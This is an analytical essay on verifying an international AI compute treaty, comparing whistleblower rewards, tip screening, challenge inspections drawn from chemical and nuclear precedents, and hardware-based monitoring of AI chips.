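Chip smuggling is the AI violation best suited to an SEC-style reward, because the violator is usually a company, the goods have a price, and American law already allows the government to fine the people responsible. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. If officials collected a $100 million fine from one of these networks, the person who reported it could receive between $10 million and $30 million.

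Rounds's bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would create such rewards at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The House appears not to have voted on either bill as of early December, and both face the same January deadline as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

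The Senate's text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), sets the reward at 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected, a range copied from the SEC. Anyone could send a report anonymously, but the department could require a name before it paid. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. To discourage fabricated reports, the department would pay only for information submitted under penalty of perjury, and officials could bar a person who had sent several reports that were not credible. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

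Foreigners would be eligible, which matters because much of the smuggling takes place outside the United States. A warehouse manager in Malaysia could report a shipment to Washington and claim a share of the fine. But the ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce against a Malaysian employer, and the bill would let American officials share the informant's identity with foreign police on terms the department considers appropriate.

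The bill does not expressly exclude people who took part in the smuggling, so the chip broker who kept silent for fear of prosecution might now have a reason to confess. But it offers no immunity and generally bars awards for information obtained through a crime, so a broker would need a lawyer's advice before relying on it.

The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, predicts that new penalties would cover the cost of the reward programme. That seems plausible for the big networks, but the sums are smaller for the modest clusters that the MIRI draft would regulate. Seventeen H100 chips cost about $500,000, so if the fine were twice their value, a reporter's 10–30% share would be $100,000 to $300,000. That might persuade a delivery driver to report, but few AI researchers would risk their careers for it.

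### When the violator is a state

A treaty can use the same method against a company that cheats without its government's knowledge, because the government can fine the company and share the money with the person who reported it. If the government ordered the violation, there will be no fine. The other parties might impose sanctions or demand more inspections, but neither would raise money to pay that person.

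Szilard proposed that the accused government pay the award directly. A guilty government would probably deny everything and refuse to pay, so someone else would have to hold the money beforehand. If the United States and China each deposited $1 billion with a neutral body when they joined the treaty, that body could pay 20 awards of $100 million. The governments might accept this more readily if they got back any money left when the treaty ended.

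A fixed award from such a fund would bring back the problem of collusion. Renting a thousand H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $1.5 million a month, which buys enough computation for a training run beyond the MIRI draft's limit. A small group could train a forbidden model, have one member report it and share a $100 million award. The treaty would need to exclude anyone who had organised the violation and reserve the largest awards for projects that a few opportunists could not stage. It would also need to limit awards to serious violations, since a general bounty would encourage people to report their neighbours.

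MIRI's researchers worry that rewards could look like paying citizens to defect. An American senator would see the chip bill as rewarding people who expose a crime, but officials in Beijing would see it as offering Chinese citizens millions of dollars to give information to the American government. A Chinese bounty for reports on American laboratories would look much the same in Washington. An accused state could also claim that a paid witness had lied for money, and some of the public would believe it.

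The strength of this objection depends a lot on who pays. A rival government that offers a reward, like one that offers asylum, might really want the engineer's knowledge. A neutral fund could pay the same amount whichever country the report concerned, and only after inspectors had independently confirmed the violation. Szilard's version, in which a government publicly offers the money to its own citizens, looks least like a bribe, but it depends on that government's honesty.

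The fund could also replace what the person had lost instead of offering prizes. Rotblat was willing to cover expenses, and the same principle could extend to salary, shares and the cost of moving a family abroad. The researcher with $10 million at stake would then need $10 million for certain instead of a one-in-ten chance of $100 million. The expected cost to the fund is the same, because it would pay ten people $10 million each instead of one person $100 million. Most people would prefer the certain payment, and it would be harder to portray as a reward for treason.

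To be guaranteed, compensation has to cover honest reports that turn out to be wrong. The fund would so end up paying some people whose reports led to inspections that found nothing, and officials would have to judge whether each reporter had acted in good faith. A dishonest claimant would gain less than from a prize, because the fund only replaces losses. But an engineer who was about to be dismissed anyway could still file a doubtful report and ask the fund to replace the lost salary.

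## From a tip to an inspection

Most of the reports a treaty attracts will probably be mistaken, whether or not it pays for them, and every inspection costs money and uses up goodwill. The inspecting body therefore has to choose which few tips to pursue. Portnoy looked to human rights law for help with this choice.

### Portnoy's three steps

His model was the European Commission of Human Rights, which considered individuals' complaints against governments. Portnoy reports that the commission received more than 4,600 applications between 1953 and 1970. It rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the accused government to comment, and about 150 more after hearing the government's side. Many of the remaining 53 raised the same issue, so only about 18 separate cases went on to the European Court of Human Rights or a committee of ministers.

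He proposed three similar steps for arms control. The international authority would first send each report to a rival of the accused state. The rival would check the report against its own satellite photographs and information from its spies, and drop the matter if nothing seemed wrong. If the rival was still worried, the accused state would have to explain itself by providing documents or, where necessary, admitting inspectors. The accused state would face sanctions if it could neither show that it had obeyed the treaty nor correct the violation.

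The commission's figures suggest that an international body can screen out most complaints early, but they don't show that an arms-control body would keep the right ones. The commission often applied legal tests, such as whether the applicant had tried the national courts first, whereas an inspecting body has to judge whether something hidden exists.

Portnoy expected governments to object that citizens' reports might reveal legitimate military secrets, and that a rival should not be the judge. He replied that, in theory, both sides would want to preserve a treaty they had freely signed and would not demand unreasonable proof. He conceded that international politics is often less logical.

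Another weakness of his first step is that a rival would probably drop some true tips. The rival can match a tip about an undeclared data centre with a photograph, but it would have nothing on file to match a tip that five people are testing a new training method in an ordinary office. The lack of supporting evidence should count against a tip only if satellites or spies would have noticed something had the tip been true.

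### How many true tips survive

Suppose that an inspecting body receives 1,000 tips in a year and that 5 of them are true. Its screeners pass 80 per cent of the true tips and 2 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 4 true tips and about 20 false ones, so the chance that a surviving tip is true is

(0.8 × 5) ÷ (0.8 × 5 + 0.02 × 995) ≈ 4 ÷ 24 ≈ 17%

These good screeners have raised the share of true tips from 0.5 per cent, which statisticians call the base rate, to 17 per cent. Five out of six inspections would still be visits to innocent people, because false tips far outnumbered true ones before screening.

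The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. If all 24 surviving tips concerned the same country, inspectors could follow up only 20. If they chose at random, they would reach an average of 3.3 of the 4 true tips. If the tips were evenly divided between the United States and China, the limit would be high enough for the tips alone, but the 20 inspections in each country also have to cover suspicions from satellites and intelligence agencies.

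The screeners could be stricter, or they could add another check that draws on different information. The figures below assume this check passes 90 per cent of true tips and 20 per cent of false ones.

| Method | Tips left to inspect | True tips among them | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screening described above | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Stricter screening, which passes 60% of true tips and 0.5% of false ones | 8 | 3 | 38% |
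| The original screening plus an independent check | 8 | 3.6 | 47% |

With the additional check, inspectors make about as few visits as under strict screening and lose fewer true tips. The benefit depends on the two checks being independent, which the table assumes but which is harder to arrange in practice.

### Corroboration, and how Curveball defeated it

The IAEA already compares information from different sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams: what a state declares, what inspectors learn on site, and everything else, including public sources and information from other states. For public sources, software searches the web twice a day, labels each item by country and facility, and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts, each responsible for particular countries, then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming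 or discarding the items by hand.

An inspecting body for AI could handle tips in much the same way. If someone reports an undeclared cluster in a warehouse, the analyst for that country can check the tip against the building's power supply, recent chip sales and the owner's declarations. A false tip may match one of these by chance, but is much less likely to match them all.

The method fails when analysts mistake several versions of one story for separate confirmation. This happened with Rafid al-Janabi, the Iraqi asylum seeker whose codename was Curveball. He had worked at the site where he said Iraq loaded its mobile germ laboratories, so he could describe it convincingly. German intelligence passed about a hundred reports of his claims to the Americans but would not let them question him. American analysts thought other sources supported him, but one of these was another Iraqi defector,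 whom the US Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator in 2002. Both men's claims still appeared in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route al-Janabi said the trucks took, but analysts suggested the Iraqis had put it up to deceive them. UN inspectors visited a few days after Powell's speech and found that the wall was permanent.

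Lewis, in *Verification, Compliance, and Enforcement*, thinks governments gave the intelligence on Iraq more weight than the inspectors' findings, perhaps because the intelligence was secret. She recommends keeping streams of information as separate as possible. For a body that receives tips, this would mean recording the original source of each claim and letting the people who rely on a witness question that witness. It would also mean deciding beforehand what would count against the witness's story, so that no one could later treat a contradicting detail, such as a wall in the wrong place, as a sign of a cover-up.

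### Deliberate floods and anonymous tips

A cheating government could also flood the inspectors with false tips, as Portnoy feared. If it added 1,000 false tips about its own territory to the 1,000 tips in the example, another 20 false tips would pass the screening. With 20 inspections for 44 tips, inspectors would reach only 1.8 of the 4 true ones on average, down from 3.3. A government that knows what a real violation looks like could do the same damage with 50 tips if they were good enough for 40 per cent to pass. AI makes such tips easy to write, and AI systems sometimes send false tips without anyone intending it.

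Screeners can partly defend themselves by counting people instead of messages, since a few prolific senders can account for much of the volume, as two did at the SEC. The compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose would also help. If 200 employees each make four visits a year, inspectors hear at most 800 statements, each from someone who can answer questions. The government could still order its employees to lie, but it would have to trust every one of them not to tell the inspectors about the order.

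Screeners can also prioritize tips that contain details that are easy to check, such as a chip's serial number or the date of a power failure. This is less useful against a government, which can supply accurate details about a harmless site.

Anonymous tips make it harder to count witnesses, because ten messages may come from ten people or from one. The European human rights convention barred the commission that Portnoy used as a model from considering anonymous petitions. That rule suits a court, which needs to know who is complaining, better than an inspecting body, which can verify an address and a list of serial numbers without knowing who sent them. Both versions of MIRI's Article X would let people report anonymously.

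A reasonable rule would let an anonymous tip start an inquiry but require some independent support before an inspection. Screeners could use a two-way inbox to ask the sender for missing details. Some cryptographic signatures prove that the signer belongs to a group without revealing which member signed. An engineer could use one to show that a tip came from one of an AI developer's 500 employees, which would keep out floods of tips from strangers. A state could defeat this by seizing employees' keys, or by signing false tips with the keys of people it trusts.

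### Asking the accused state

Once a tip has passed these checks, the inspecting body can ask the government for an explanation. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can question another directly or through the convention's Executive Council, and the other must answer within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the council can have experts study the matter. In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the accused state must acknowledge a party's question within 36 hours and answer it within five days.

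Asking the suspected government about a tip takes little effort and can clear up honest mistakes. The warehouse that draws 700 kilowatts may turn out to be a cold store. But asking also gives a guilty government several days' warning, which is enough to move a few dozen chips or delete a model, so it makes more sense for a large building than for a small cluster. Neither text requires a state to ask before it requests an inspection.

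On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. It wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. In September Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked Iranian officials about the site, and in December independent analysts used satellite images to identify it as a probable uranium-enrichment plant. ElBaradei was able to visit in February 2003. He saw a pilot plant with about 160 finished centrifuges and a far larger one under construction, meant to hold more than 50,000.

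The source of the group's information is still disputed. The group credited its own network inside Iran, while several journalists have reported that the information came from Israeli intelligence. American agencies apparently already knew of the site. Scher and colleagues cite Iran's undeclared enrichment as a case in which intelligence from member states helped the IAEA.

The dispute made little difference to the inspectors, who could see the plant for themselves, but it affects how well Natanz supports the case for insider reporting. If Iranian witnesses told the opposition group about the plant, insider reporting worked, although the report went to exiles and not to the IAEA. If a foreign agency used the group to publish what its spies or satellites had already found, Natanz is a success for espionage. Advocates of societal verification should not rely heavily on the case until it is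 clear where the group got its information.

The origin of the evidence also matters in a current case. In September 2026 *The New York Times* described a dossier of photographs, videos and intercepted messages about a secret Sudanese army unit that made chlorine weapons. ynet's *היחידה הסודית* (2026) says the dossier came from an intelligence agency in the Middle East. According to *Sudan Military Faces Scrutiny Over Chlorine Bombs* (2026), experts found the evidence compelling but wanted independent checks on the ground, and Sudan's army called the allegations baseless.

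Sudan had already said it was ready to cooperate with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). By 23 November some states had formally asked Sudan to explain itself under Article IX. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, offered technical help and appealed to governments to share what they knew, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

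Sudan sits on the Executive Council, which is examining the allegations. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that other African states will take over Sudan's and Rwanda's seats in May 2027.

### Inspections on demand

If the answer does not satisfy the other parties, they can send inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a government can request such an inspection. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). An insider who writes to the OPCW therefore also needs a state to take up the case.

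A member state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, but it must supply the information behind its suspicion. The director-general chooses the inspection team and gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither state involved may vote.

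The inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and an annex allows it to keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours after arrival. Including the 12 hours' notice, it has about five days to prepare.

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after the attack in Douma.

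Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to share its evidence, which may endanger a source. If the accused state uses the five days to clean up, the inspectors may find nothing, and it can then claim to be innocent. It might also demand an inspection in return. If the accuser has abused the procedure, the council can consider making it pay some of the costs. States can instead turn to quiet talks or to special missions, such as those that investigated chemical attacks in Syria. Lewis argues that challenge inspections still deter cheating, and that a state shows good faith by agreeing to be subject to them. That deterrent has probably weakened, because each of the 29 years without a request has made a first one seem more hostile.

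MIRI's researchers modelled their procedure on this one but changed who decides. The version of paragraph 3 of *Article X* on the book's website differs from the later one mainly in the vote.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft, website version | MIRI draft, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can start an inspection | A member state's request | A party's request or the treaty body's own analysis | The same |
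| Who must approve it | Nobody, but three-quarters of the council can stop it | A majority of the council | The whole council, by consensus |
| When inspectors get access | Up to about five days after notice | Within 24 hours of the decision | The same |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The director-general | The inspected and requesting parties both approve them | The same |
| Yearly limit for each party | None | 20, unless a majority changes it | 20, unless the council changes it by consensus |

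The treaty body's own analysis can lead to an inspection, which is an improvement for insiders because they would not need a government to adopt their report. The vote is a step backward because, under the later version's consensus rule, either of the council's two founding members could veto an inspection of itself. A majority rule would help only once other countries joined the council, because a majority of two is both members.

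Negotiators could instead copy the Chemical Weapons Convention and let an inspection go ahead unless members other than the two states concerned vote to stop it. An agreement with only two members would have nobody left to vote, so the limit of 20 inspections a year would be the main protection against abuse. Both governments might reject this, but people have little reason to risk prison to trigger an inspection if the suspected state can refuse it.

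The rule on inspectors creates a smaller problem, which is that an accused state could reject everyone who knows how to examine a training cluster. The draft reduces this risk by having the treaty body keep lists of pre-approved inspectors, so that a state could not start objecting on the day of an inspection. It does not specify who would approve the team alongside the accused state if the inspection arose from a tip rather than a party's request.

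Access within 24 hours is fast by the standards of arms control. During that day, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left, so it would be hard to remove a thousand H100s in secret. But someone inside could delete a model and its training records in minutes, so inspectors would be more likely to prove that a state had hidden chips than what it had used them for.

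### When a state refuses

A state can also break its promise to let inspectors in. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples at North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon, and the results suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both sites, a procedure the agency uses when a state's declarations and routine inspections leave important questions open.

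The IAEA's governors looked at the photographs and supported the request. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but never allowed the special inspection.

The evidence here came from two independent sources, and no insider had to risk anything to provide it. It persuaded the governors, but North Korea still did not let the inspectors in. The request was still useful because other governments inferred from the refusal that North Korea probably had something to hide, and they began to negotiate with it on that basis. An AI treaty could explicitly treat a refusal as a violation in itself, with a penalty the parties agreed on beforehand.

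States can weaken inspections more quietly by not paying for them. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid its share, and that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The United States and China would probably be both the largest funders of an AI inspectorate and the countries it inspected most.

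### What inspectors can conclude

Inspectors who find nothing have not shown that the tip was false. In the earlier example, a tip that passed the screening had one chance in six of being true. If inspectors would discover a real violation 70 per cent of the time, the chance that the tip is true after an empty-handed visit is

(1/6 × 0.3) ÷ (1/6 × 0.3 + 5/6) ≈ 6%

This is too low to justify accusing anyone, but it is more than ten times the original 0.5 per cent. The screeners should keep the tip on file in case a second witness names the same site.

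Inspectors who confirm a violation may not be able to say who committed it. By October 2025, Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The British government said that three OPCW reports had confirmed violations along the front line, and it supported Ukraine's request for help in identifying the perpetrators. An inspector who found an illegal cluster would also have to work out who was responsible if the chips belonged to a front company that the government denied knowing.

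The decision then passes to diplomats. Lewis notes that evidence from inspections rarely reaches a court. Governments argue over it in a treaty's council, in the Security Council or in the press. She thinks governments have usually been better at detecting violations than at acting on them. The IAEA's governors formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, more than three years after the announcement about Natanz.

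### Evidence that points back to the reporter

A careful council will want the original documents, details that only an insider would know, and a chance to question the witness, all of which American analysts lacked in the case of Curveball. This evidence can also reveal who the witness is. Suppose an engineer copies a page from a training log that only five people can open. If the council shows the page to the accused government, the government's security officers will have five suspects. If the screeners describe the page to the council without showing it, the engineer is safer, but the council has to trust the screeners' description.

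The existing texts favour disclosure. The chemical convention requires an accuser to include all appropriate information in its request, which the director-general then passes to the accused state. The later MIRI draft would give the United States and China everything the treaty body receives.

The inspecting body can sometimes avoid the problem by using the tip only to decide where to look. If the tip is about a warehouse, a friendly government could measure the heat from the warehouse roof and request an inspection based on that measurement alone. Roughly this kind of evidence persuaded the IAEA's governors in 1993. Heat measurements would not help find five people working in an office, because the office would not be unusually warm.

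Random inspections could give informants some cover. If inspectors made ten random visits a year to 200 declared data centres, each centre would have a 5 per cent chance of a visit, so a visit would not necessarily mean that somebody had talked. But ten random visits among 10,000 warehouses would give each a 0.1 per cent chance, and a government whose one secret warehouse was inspected would suspect a leak. The MIRI draft would also need a separate clause for random visits, because it allows challenge inspections only on credible information.

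A third possibility is a small panel from neutral countries that questions the witness in private and tells the council only how credible the report is. The accused state would object that it could not answer evidence it had not seen. That objection is much stronger against sanctions than against an inspection, which gives the state a chance to show that the report is wrong. The treaty could therefore allow an inspection on the panel's word but require evidence gathered by the inspectors themselves before any sanctions.

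The panel would still have to decide how much to reveal in each case, and the person at risk should have a say. An engineer who has left the country with their family may be willing to let the council see everything. One who still works on the project may prefer that the inspectors wait, even if the violation continues.

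## Insider reports compared with technical monitoring

An inspecting body that acts on an engineer's report has to consider what might happen to the engineer, whereas it can act on a power meter reading without putting anyone in danger. But instruments have weaknesses too, and many proposals for verifying an AI treaty combine instruments with reports from people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found that five included protection for whistleblowers.

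### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe combining six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. In principle, each layer alone could check compliance with a whole agreement.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The AI chip keeps a signed record of the code and data it has run | Researchers have often broken such features, and owners might have to replace insecure chips |
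| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the owner's declaration | The strongest version requires new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work to see whether the totals add up | The results are imprecise, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
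| Whistleblower programmes | Employees deliberately tell inspectors about violations | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistent answers | They depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking to look for violations | They are adversarial, and other countries cannot easily check the findings |

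### How soon they could be ready

Governments could start using the people-based methods first. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that whistleblower programmes and interviews would take less than a year to set up. They gave longer estimates for three chip-based methods:

- one to four years for secure areas on a chip that run only approved code;
- two to four years for chips that reveal their location by how quickly they answer a signal;
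- two to five years for a tamper-proof enclosure whose own processor monitors the chip.

Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of these figures, which assume political will as strong as that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Funding so far suggests much less urgency. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for monitoring enclosures in 2024, and expected grants of $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

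*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a cryptographic hash of everything that passes and give inspectors only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors would later choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that can rerun the work. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, a check of 3,200 records would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but would not directly stop the work.

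Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. But *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of such a tap, reports that Amodo rated most of the tasks its approach needs as not started or not on track.

The most advanced methods check inference, the running of a finished model. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an answer came from the intended model by checking a random sample of the computation, which cuts the time needed from minutes to milliseconds. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. Training is harder to check, and the measurements in *Infrastructure for Verifiable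 AI* (2026) cover only inference, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, far below the scale of the runs that a treaty would limit. For the first year or more of an AI treaty signed this winter, a government would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, satellites and people who report violations.

### The case for relying on instruments

The best argument for monitoring instruments is that a state can use them to show that it is complying with the rules. With a trustworthy meter on every rack, an operator can account for a whole year's computing. An insider can reveal a violation, but nobody can vouch for every project in a country. Instruments also measure quantities, which matters when a rule is defined by a number of operations, and they run continuously. Harack points out that newer instruments can also protect the operator's secrets.

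It is much harder to know what to conclude when nobody reports anything. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a secret project. If 200 people would know about it, the chance of at least one report within a year could be 87 per cent, as in the earlier example. After a year of silence, the chance that the project exists falls to

(0.1 × 0.13) ÷ (0.1 × 0.13 + 0.9) ≈ 1.4%

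If only 20 people would know about a violation, a year without reports lowers the estimated chance of one from about 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. If managers had chosen those 20 for their loyalty, the estimate would stay close to 10 per cent. Inspectors do not know which case applies, or whether fear explains the silence. If a meter stops sending readings, by contrast, inspectors know at once that something needs explaining.

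Inspectors can make an absence of insider reports somewhat more informative. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests having five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no banned research is under way. This takes little effort, but Scher thinks it would not work against a highly competent adversary. Reports of minor breaches would be better evidence, because employees who regularly report late declarations or broken seals evidently know about the reporting channel and dare to use it, at least for small matters.

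### The case for relying on people

People can notice things that nobody has built an instrument to measure. A network tap may show that a cluster was disconnected for six hours, but a technician may know that a manager ordered this to hide a computing job. An engineer can recognise that a safety test listed in the company's declaration never took place. Insiders may also know whether a company acted alone or on government orders, which inspectors need to know before they accuse a state.

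Monitoring instruments also need access that governments may refuse. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) warns that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Few armies would let a rival attach a monitor to their drones. An officer who knows that a drone can fire without human approval could report it without one.

Technical monitoring reaches into people's homes as limits on computing power get lower. Baker and colleagues equate the computing power of 100 high-end gaming cards with that of 33 H100 chips, so about 50 cards would match the smallest cluster that the MIRI draft would regulate. Scher considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive by comparison.

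Advances in AI may also make some technical evidence less trustworthy. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but greatly increase disinformation, making human sources more important. The article is about spies, and AI can write false tips too, but inspectors can question a witness in person. This is a good reason to value the face-to-face visits Baker and colleagues propose.

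### Whether the two reinforce each other

Potential insiders also make technical monitoring harder to defeat, because the specialists who help a state fool a monitor could reveal the deception. Hiding a data centre from satellites can also create witnesses. Baker and colleagues note that a state putting one underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built an underwater data centre.

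Technical monitoring can add potential witnesses, because the better the instruments are, the more people a cheat must involve to defeat them. Five accomplices who each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a year would add only a 5 per cent chance of exposure that year. Sometimes one person can defeat an instrument alone. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020 with a laptop.

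Insiders can also help inspectors choose which records to check. With the hashing device, a check of 3,200 random records would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a violation that affected one record in a million. But if an employee names the day and the cluster, inspectors can ask for those records. The operator cannot replace the data without changing the hashes, so the tip remains useful even if it arrives months late.

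Some forms of monitoring could discourage people from reporting. Scher's options include monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure offices where personal devices are banned. These would make secret research harder, but also make it harder for an employee to collect evidence or contact an inspector unnoticed. Scher would have inspectors oversee the software, but unless they also kept its records from the employer, the company could use those records to look for employees who had reported it.

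### Three violations

A state that cheats will choose the method least likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is therefore only about as strong as its weakest check. Three possible violations would test different parts of the system.

The first is a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can still find most sites with about 10,000 H100s if the owner does not disguise them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. They cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site with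 10,000 to 100,000 chips by disguising it.

A thousand H100s can exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about a month, but satellites reliably reveal only sites with at least ten times as many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a thorough search of ownership records would leave about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips unaccounted for, which is enough for a thousand sites of that smaller size. Reports from builders, guards and suppliers are therefore especially valuable for finding such sites, and inspectors can confirm what they report. Instruments could keep the number of hidden chips from growing. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to find the chips that owners had hidden before the treaty began.

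The second violation is a banned algorithm that five people develop in an office. Scher cites a 2025 study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size, and the MIRI draft does not regulate clusters that small.

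Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. But the chance that someone would report a group of five within a year would again be about 5 per cent, or less if its members were loyal. Inspectors might have a better chance later. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the group may need to test its ideas on a large, monitored cluster, where the MIRI draft's check for unfamiliar algorithms could expose it. Criminal penalties may be more effective than either kind of detection. Scher guesses that they would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

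The third is an oversized training run in a declared facility, which should suit instruments best. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 690,000 chip-hours. Inspectors can rule out a run of that size within the month if they can account for more than 90 per cent of the site's chip-hours. If the operator spreads the run over ten months, inspectors have to account for more than 99 per cent. To rule out a run of 10²² operations within a single month, which would need approval under the MIRI draft, they can leave only 0.1 per cent of the chip-hours unaccounted for.

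Baker and colleagues expect power measurements to leave significant margins of error, so inspectors would also need to check what the chips were doing. One reply in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, an online discussion of a MIRI paper, recommends that inspectors start with inference and audit finished models until they can verify training directly. An audit might find that a model is suspiciously capable, but only if the operator hands over the right model. Engineers could report a false declaration sooner. If 200 of them knew about a run that took a thousand chips a month, there would be a 15 per cent chance of a report within that month. The chance would be higher if the operator slowed the run to fool the power meters.

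### When both would fail

Technical monitoring and insider reporting would be most likely to fail together if a small, loyal group worked on hardware that nobody monitored. Insiders could still expose a project whose hardware is hard to monitor. For example, if a state trained a model on thousands of home computers, inspectors could miss the machines, but Baker and colleagues expect that the project would need so many people that someone might report it.

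AI systems that can do research could remove that protection, because a banned project would then need chips but hardly any human experts. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially because a few people could run many copies of such a model on a cluster too small to find. Scher therefore also proposes to keep these models from spreading by limiting their development and securing them against theft. The security would have to be in place before the treaty, because a state that had already copied a capable model could keep using it.

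Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could hold back a given level of capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They think verification is mainly useful for detecting the newest capabilities early enough for governments to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

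## Whether insiders can report from a repressive state

A power meter gives the same reading in a democracy and a dictatorship, but an engineer in a dictatorship takes a much greater risk by talking to inspectors. Cold War critics doubted that citizens' reporting could work in a closed society at all. The same doubt leads to an objection about fairness, which has four steps:

- insiders in open societies often disclose their governments' secrets;
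- repressive governments punish disclosure so harshly that insiders stay silent;
- a treaty that relies on reports will therefore expose violations mainly in open societies;
- this gives the repressive side an advantage.

The gap between open and closed countries could be very large. Suppose 200 people in each of two countries know of a violation, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year in the open country and a 0.05 per cent chance in the closed one. The chance of at least one report that year is then 87 per cent in the open country and 10 per cent in the closed one. About 4,000 people in the closed country would have to know of the violation for the chance of a report to reach 87 per cent there.

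### How well the objection holds up

Secrets leak from open societies less than the objection assumes. The NSA kept PRISM secret for about six years, and the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from the men at Tuskegee for about 25 years before the public found out. But outsiders can also learn about an open society from its budgets, newspapers and opposition politicians. Portnoy relied mainly on these to check the United States, and only secondarily on letters from citizens. This part of the asymmetry between open and repressive states exists whether or not a treaty invites anyone to report.

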